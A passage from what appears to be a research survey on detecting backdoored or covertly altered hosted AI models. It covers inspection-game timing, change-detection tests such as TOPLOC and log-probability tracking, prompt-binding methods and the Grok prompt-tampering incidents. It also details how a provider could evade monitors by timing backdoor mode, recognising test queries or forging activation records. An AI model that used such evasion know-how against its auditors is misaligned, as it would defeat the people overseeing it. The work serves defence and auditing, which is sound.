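| STRIP | 100, or 10 in an easy case | 6.1 ms added to 4.6 ms, with 10 copies | Customer, if the service returns confidence scores |
| Scale-Up | 5 by default | About 5%, with all copies in one batch | Customer |
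| TeCo | Up to 75 | Much longer than IBD-PSC's | Customer |
| IBD-PSC | 5, on altered copies of the model | Very small, with five times the memory | Only someone with the weights |
| Activation probe | None | 0.067% in Gao's test | Host of the model |

### When the provider can see the inspection coming

The formula for random inspections fails if the provider can time backdoor mode around the inspections. Suppose the customer inspects every day from 9:00 to 9:15, and the provider removes the switch token for those 15 minutes. The backdoor is then on about 99% of the time, so an inspection at a random moment would almost certainly coincide with it. But detection depends on the share of actual inspections that take place during backdoor mode, which here is zero.

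Besides using the time of day, a provider with 1,000 customers could turn on the backdoor for only one of them, and an auditor with a separate account would always see clean mode. The provider could also recognise the copies that STRIP or Scale-Up sends and answer them in clean mode, or attach the switch token for a single request. If backdoor mode lasts one second, randomly timed inspections would have to run about three times a second to have a 95% chance of catching it.

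Game theorists call this timing problem an inspection game, and have applied it to areas such as arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains the basic result, which is that neither side can settle on a fixed choice. The provider does best to attack if the customer never inspects. Constant inspection makes the provider behave, but the inspections then waste money, and if the customer stops them, the provider attacks again. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random.

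von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works out the right probabilities when an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover. Take a provider who wants to attack once in 30 days, gains 1 if undetected, and loses *b* if the attack falls on a day with an inspection. With one inspection to spend, the customer should use it on the first day with probability 1/(30 + *b*). If it is still unused on the second day, the probability rises to 1/(29 + *b*), and so on. With *b* = 1, this makes every day equally likely except the last, which is twice as likely as the others.

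One inspection does not deter much. The provider's expected gain is 29/(30 + *b*), where *b* is the penalty divided by the prize. This is 0.94 when the penalty equals the prize, and ten inspections reduce it to 0.38. A heavier penalty can do more than extra inspections. If the penalty is 99 times the prize, a single inspection cuts the expected gain to 0.22. A contract with large damages, or a provider with a reputation to lose, could make up for a small inspection budget.

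The customer does even better by announcing the probabilities in advance and sticking to them, while keeping the actual days secret. Von Stengel shows that the other side will then obey the rules as long as any inspections remain. After the last inspection, nothing deters the provider from breaking them, so the customer should not reveal that the inspection budget has run out.

This assumes that an inspection on the day of an attack always finds it, and that the provider must decide whether to attack before knowing if an inspection will come. The second assumption can fail for a hosted service, because the inspection arrives as a request and the provider can decide after seeing it. Random timing then deters attacks only if inspection requests look like normal traffic.

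FlipIt, a game introduced by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, deals with secret takeovers in continuous time. Two players compete for a resource, such as a password. Either can seize it at any moment by paying a fixed cost, and neither finds out who holds it except by making a move. Each player's score is

share of time in control − cost per move × moves per unit of time

The defender's best schedule depends on what the attacker learns. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, against an attacker who learns nothing during the game, evenly spaced moves with a random starting time beat any schedule with random gaps and the same average rate. In the ten-minute example, evenly spaced inspections cover the month with a third as many visits. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds insiders to the game, models regular defensive checks in the same way.

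Even spacing is the worst choice against an attacker who can find out when the defender last moved. The attacker works out the interval, moves just after each defensive move and keeps control nearly all the time. The defender can prevent this by drawing the gaps from an exponential distribution, which makes the chance of a move in the next minute the same however long ago the last one was. Knowing when the last move happened then doesn't help the attacker. Van Dijk and colleagues found in simulations that adding a short fixed wait after each move does slightly better. They leave open which schedule is best.

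If a customer inspects at random, with exponentially distributed gaps between inspections averaging one day, the chance that an inspection falls during any particular ten-minute attack is 0.7%. If the provider attacks every day for a year, the chance that an inspection falls during at least one attack is 92%, even if the provider sees every past inspection. Occasional random inspections are therefore a threat mainly to a provider who attacks repeatedly.

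Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, also ask when a defender can make the attacker give up. In their model of password theft, a defender facing an attacker who watches the defender's moves does best to drive the attacker out if an attack costs at least about 1.17 times as much as a reset. Suppose a reset costs $17 and the account is worth $2 a day. If stealing the password costs $20, the defender should change it every ten days on average, which leaves the thief no reason to try. If stealing it costs $18, it is better to reset every 66 days and accept some thefts.

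A defender facing a switch token does not meet this condition, because attaching 3 kilobytes of numbers costs the provider almost nothing, while each inspection costs the customer money. FlipIt also has no penalty for being caught. In FlipIt, a defensive move takes the resource back, whereas an inspection leaves the switch token in place. FlipIt's advice on timing still applies, but the deterrent has to come from a penalty outside the game.

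Bowers and colleagues apply their results to audits of cloud services, a problem close to the customer's. They note that the provider normally sees every audit, and they recommend spot checks at unpredictable times, disguised as ordinary requests and spread thinly among them. They leave the design of these audits to future work. MNTD's queries would be hard to disguise because they start as random noise. Tests for a changed prompt also need to be disguised, although some can use ordinary inputs.

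### Why a large sample does not reveal the backdoor

A developer who cannot test every possible input may try to estimate rare failures from a large sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then using the highest probabilities to predict the risk across far more queries. The forecasts depend on the test queries being representative of later ones. The paper also considers searching for queries that cause the behaviour, but warns that such a search can focus on the wrong queries.

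When a provider can switch a backdoor on and off, a test can use representative queries and still miss the attack because the backdoor was off. Suppose a customer sends 3 million images in clean mode and sees no attack. The customer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, but only for clean mode. The provider trained the model to classify even triggered images correctly in that mode, so there may be no rare failures to extrapolate from. In backdoor mode, one additional vector changes the calculation for every image, and the attack succeeds on 97.9% of images with the trigger.

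Spreading the sample over the whole month does not solve this. The share of triggered images that get the attacker's answer at random moments is

(1 − *f*) · share in clean mode + *f* · share in backdoor mode

With ten minutes of backdoor mode in 30 days, the second term is only 0.02%. Even a customer who had the trigger would struggle to notice that among ordinary mistakes. But the attacker chooses the moment, and an accomplice who uploads the picture during the agreed ten minutes succeeds 97.9% of the time. Updating the forecast with live traffic, which the paper suggests for other risks, would detect the change only after the accomplice's pictures had started to arrive, and only if someone noticed the wrong answers.

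## Observing deployed services for a changed prompt

A customer can also check only whether the service has changed since someone approved it, instead of looking for the backdoor. This requires neither a trigger nor a theory of how the backdoor works. If an auditor approved a system in March and exactly the same system is running in June, the auditor's findings still apply. The customer can compare the service's outputs over time, or the provider can supply evidence of which prompt it is using.

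### Comparing outputs over time

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a statistical comparison of two sets of answers. (This is not the Gao behind STRIP.) One set comes from the service. The other comes from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then compute

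average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same system, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger result is suspicious, the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times, recompute the result each time, and see how often it is at least as large as the original.

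With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of models that had been compressed or watermarked, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It also detected further training of a small Llama model more than half the time after 42 steps. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of Llama models, in audits that cost less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

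A service that also returns token probabilities reveals much more per query. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process requests in varying groups. The test therefore compares averages:

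S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

In laboratory tests, this method detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. One step of LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights, changed the weights about 3,000 times less, and every method performed poorly on changes of that kind. One query an hour costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for an hourly version of Gao and colleagues' test.

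Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked the companies about some of these, two said they could not share details and two did not answer. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

Their next method needs only the text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for inputs on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. A model chooses token *i* with probability

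exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *z*ᵢ is the token's score and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, so the model picks each half the time. If a small change raises one score by 0.05, that token's share at a temperature of 1 rises only to 51%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%. The model used to alternate between two words and now nearly always gives the same one, which a customer can see in a handful of queries.

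Five such inputs, sent three times each, detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87. In a field trial, daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

Both papers name changed system prompts as something to detect, but neither tests one. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares 3,000 short book reviews that Llama 3 70B wrote with its normal system prompt with 3,000 it wrote after the prompt gained a sentence calling it the "darkest and saddest" model. The added sentence began by telling the model to ignore what followed, but average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, still fell from 0.584 to 0.420. A sentence calling it the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered sentiment, to 0.480. The test therefore detected that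 the prompt had changed, but the direction of the shift was a poor guide to what the new sentence said.

The difference was so clear that a few hundred reviews of each kind would probably have been enough to detect it. However, the added sentence affected reviews in general, but a backdoor rule would not.

| Test | Queries per check | Cost | Smallest change detected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
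| Gao and colleagues' comparison of answers | 250 | Under $1 per audit | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time | Time to collect the answers |
| Token probabilities | 10 in the laboratory, 24 before and 24 after in the field | $0.14 a year for hourly queries | One step of fine-tuning | About a day with hourly queries |
| Near-tied inputs | 15 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | One step of fine-tuning | At least four days in the field trial, which counted only lasting changes |
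| Dima and colleagues' comparison of sentiment | 3,000 per condition | Not reported | One added sentence in the system prompt | Time to collect the reviews |

Some audits are designed to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model, so they deliberately ignore changes like a new prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) counts undocumented default system prompts as legitimate variation that an audit should tolerate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) aims to flag a different model but not new settings on the same one. Its method flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes. A clean result from either audit therefore doesn't show that the prompt is unchanged.

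### Would a customer notice one added vector?

Nobody appears to have run a change test on Yang and colleagues' SWARM attack. Its distillation term makes the switch token harder to detect than an arbitrary change, but still detectable. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 1.55 percentage points lower in backdoor mode, so when the provider attaches the token, the model's answer must change from right to wrong on at least 1.55% of ordinary images, averaged across tasks.

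A customer could test for a changed prompt by saving the service's answers to a set of ordinary images at approval, then sending the same images later and comparing the answers. If 1.55% of answers change, 192 images give a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. Repeating this test every ten minutes for 30 days would take about 829,000 model runs. That would cost $829 at the earlier example price, compared with $285,000 for repeating the Scale-Up experiment.

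The customer would probably need fewer images if they chose ones that the classifier scores almost equally for two classes, the equivalent of Chauvin and colleagues' near-tied inputs. Confidence scores would help even more, since an extra vector should shift them slightly on almost every image. Either way, the customer would first have to send the images several times to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

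Timing is a harder problem, because a test that pools results over a long period can miss a brief change completely. With hourly queries, a ten-minute attack has a one in six chance of affecting any query. If it does, that query is averaged with 23 normal ones. In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if S was above 1. To raise S above 1, the one altered query would have to shift the log probabilities by an average of 24, which is a change in the probabilities by a factor of more than 20 billion.

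The same weakness appears when a provider changes only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a large Llama model with those from a compressed version. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service.

As with other inspections, the provider may recognise the test. A request containing only "x" is conspicuous, and a provider could store a hash of every image it receives, which would reveal any image sent twice. Chauvin and colleagues accept that a provider could return consistent answers only to monitoring queries, but argue that it would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and greater damage to its reputation if discovered. These risks may deter a company that is quietly saving money, but are less likely to deter one that has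 already planted a backdoor.

Test results are limited evidence even when nobody evades the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' method to resold access to commercial models, warns that passing does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Those prompts will not include inputs with a secret trigger. An alarm does not prove that the prompt has changed, since new hardware or a software update can also change the outputs.

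### Binding the provider to an approved prompt

The simplest way for a provider to commit to a prompt is to publish its cryptographic hash at approval. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the string. Publishing the hash does not reveal the prompt, but if the prompt is short, the provider should add random characters before hashing so that outsiders cannot guess the text and check their guess. Anyone who later obtains the prompt can confirm that it is the approved one.

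Checking a file's hash works well when the user's own software loads the file. An AI agent can store the hash of each tool description or instruction file that its user approves, and refuse to load a file that has changed. The check works badly for a hosted service, because the provider can leave the approved file unchanged and load a switch token from somewhere else, and the published hash will still be correct.

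**Signed records.** *AEX* (2026) proposes that a service attach a signed statement to each response, covering the user's request, any recorded changes to it, and the output. The user's software recomputes the statement's hashes and checks the signature, which can expose an intermediary that inserts instructions between the user and the model's host. But the signature shows only that the signer vouches for the record, so a dishonest host can sign a record that leaves out the instructions it added.

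**Trusted hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot alter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how a user can check such a program from a distance:

1. The processor loads the program into the sealed area and computes a measurement, which identifies the exact code.
2. The program answers a request and hashes the request and answer together.
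3. The hardware signs the measurement and the hash with a key that traces back to a company such as Intel or Amazon.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the published source code.

Whether the user's check covers the prompt depends on how the program receives it. In the procedure described, the program can also take a secret input, which neither the measurement nor the hash includes. If the provider supplies the system prompt this way, it can replace the prompt without affecting the check. To prevent this, the prompt must be part of the measured program, or the program must refuse any prompt whose hash differs from the approved one. The program must also have no way to load extra vectors.

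Such a program would complete Lin and colleagues' proposal for confidential audits of system prompts. An auditor could read the prompt in private and publish its hash, and users could then confirm that the service still uses that prompt. They would have to trust the auditor, the hardware maker and whoever checked the source code.

This protection slows the model modestly. In tests by Cai and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one graphics processor, it reduced output speed by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15% with a single request. They see adoption as the main barrier, because providers need suitable hardware and must choose to offer the checks.

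**Recomputing answers.** A verifier who has the model and the approved prompt can repeat some of the provider's work. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens, and compresses each record to 258 bytes. The verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the numbers roughly match. Different hardware causes small discrepancies, so the check allows up to 38 of the 128 numbers to differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its approximate size.

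TOPLOC is unusual in that it was tested directly on changed prompts. Ong and colleagues added instructions, some only four tokens long, to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid discussing homelessness and poverty, or praise tacos. Every altered run had at least 67 mismatches, while unaltered runs on various hardware had at most 28. Ong and colleagues still warn that minor changes to a prompt are much harder to detect.

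A switch token like SWARM's could be one of those harder cases. TOPLOC compares the last hidden layer, and SWARM's distillation term keeps the features of ordinary images looking the same at that layer, so the attack would in effect have been trained to pass this kind of check. On an image with the trigger, those features have to change enough to produce a different answer, so rechecking live inputs would work better than rechecking a fixed set of test images. Comparing an earlier layer might also help, since the distillation term does not constrain it.

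A dishonest provider has an easier way to avoid detection. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that records of internal activity show only that a model could have processed a text, not that it wrote it. The provider could generate an answer with a poisoned prompt, run the finished answer through the model with the approved prompt, and submit the records from the second run, which would match perfectly.

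Karvonen and colleagues therefore also check the choice of each token. The provider and verifier agree on the random seed, which leaves the provider almost no freedom in choosing tokens, and more than 98% of tokens then match exactly. Where the tokens differ, the verifier measures how far its own copy of the model scored its token above the provider's. Suppose the service answers "negative" for a review that is clearly positive under the approved prompt. With the same seed, the verifier's copy would almost certainly choose "positive", and by a wide margin. Checking tokens is therefore a better test for backdoors than checking the internal records alone, provided that the verifier rechecks that particular answer and knows the full prompt.

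A customer who has the model and the prompt could host the system themselves instead of recomputing the service's answers. Recomputation makes most sense for large models, where checking a sample of answers costs far less than serving them all. For closed commercial models, only the developer or an auditor with access to the weights could recompute answers.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or the prompt. The user has to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, not the provider or the chip maker. If the provider has committed to a hash of the prompt, the proof can also show that the service used that prompt. These proofs are slow to produce. Ong and colleagues calculate that one existing system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. Even for MobileNet, a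 smaller image classifier designed for phones, Gao and colleagues cite a proof that took 41 minutes for a single prediction.

| Method | What it proves | What the user must trust | Does it cover the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | A file is identical to the approved one | That the service actually uses the file | Yes, but not its use by a hosted service |
| Signed record | The signer vouches for the request, recorded changes and output | The signer | Only if the signer reports it honestly |
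| Trusted hardware | A particular program produced the answer | The hardware maker and the review of the code | Only if the program contains the prompt or checks its hash |
| TOPLOC | The model and prompt are consistent with the text | The verifier's copy of both | Yes, but the provider can create the record afterwards |
| Token check with a shared seed | The approved system would have chosen nearly the same tokens | The verifier's copy of both | Yes, for the answers rechecked |
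| Zero-knowledge proof | The computation was correct | The mathematics and the checking software | Yes, if the proof includes a committed prompt |

All of these methods check a service against what someone approved. If the approved prompt already contained a backdoor, the service would pass every check.

### Prompts that changed after release

The clearest public examples come from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the version that answers posts on X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, the changed prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. xAI normally reviews changes to prompts, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue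 Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying this process "was circumvented".

It was the second such incident that year. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. Chauvin and colleagues count a third incident in 2025, which xAI attributed to a bad update.

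Companies also change prompts on purpose. In July 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported new instructions for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

None of these accounts describes a secret trigger, so they show changed prompts rather than backdoors. The February change is closest in form to the topic triggers of Zhang, Li and colleagues, because it affected answers on one subject. But any user who asked about that subject could encounter it, whereas a backdoor is meant to serve someone who knows the trigger.

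The incidents support one part of the threat described by Yang and colleagues. A person inside a company can change a live prompt without permission, and approval before release does not prevent it. After the May incident, xAI promised stricter controls, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Publication lets outsiders read the stated prompt, but they cannot confirm that the chatbot is using it.

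People noticed the May change because Grok gave strange answers in public to users who had not asked for them. A switchable backdoor might instead give only a few wrong answers, mostly to an accomplice who wanted them. Even faults that nobody is hiding can go unnoticed. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at their peak.

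There is no known public record of a switchable prompt backdoor in a commercial service. Such backdoors may be rare, or nobody may have been in a position to see them. If 100 existed and each had a 1% chance of ever becoming public, there would still be a 37% chance of having no recorded case. The 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected in their first study don't show whether such backdoors exist either. Most were probably routine maintenance, but the outputs do not show what changed, and none of the companies they contacted explained.
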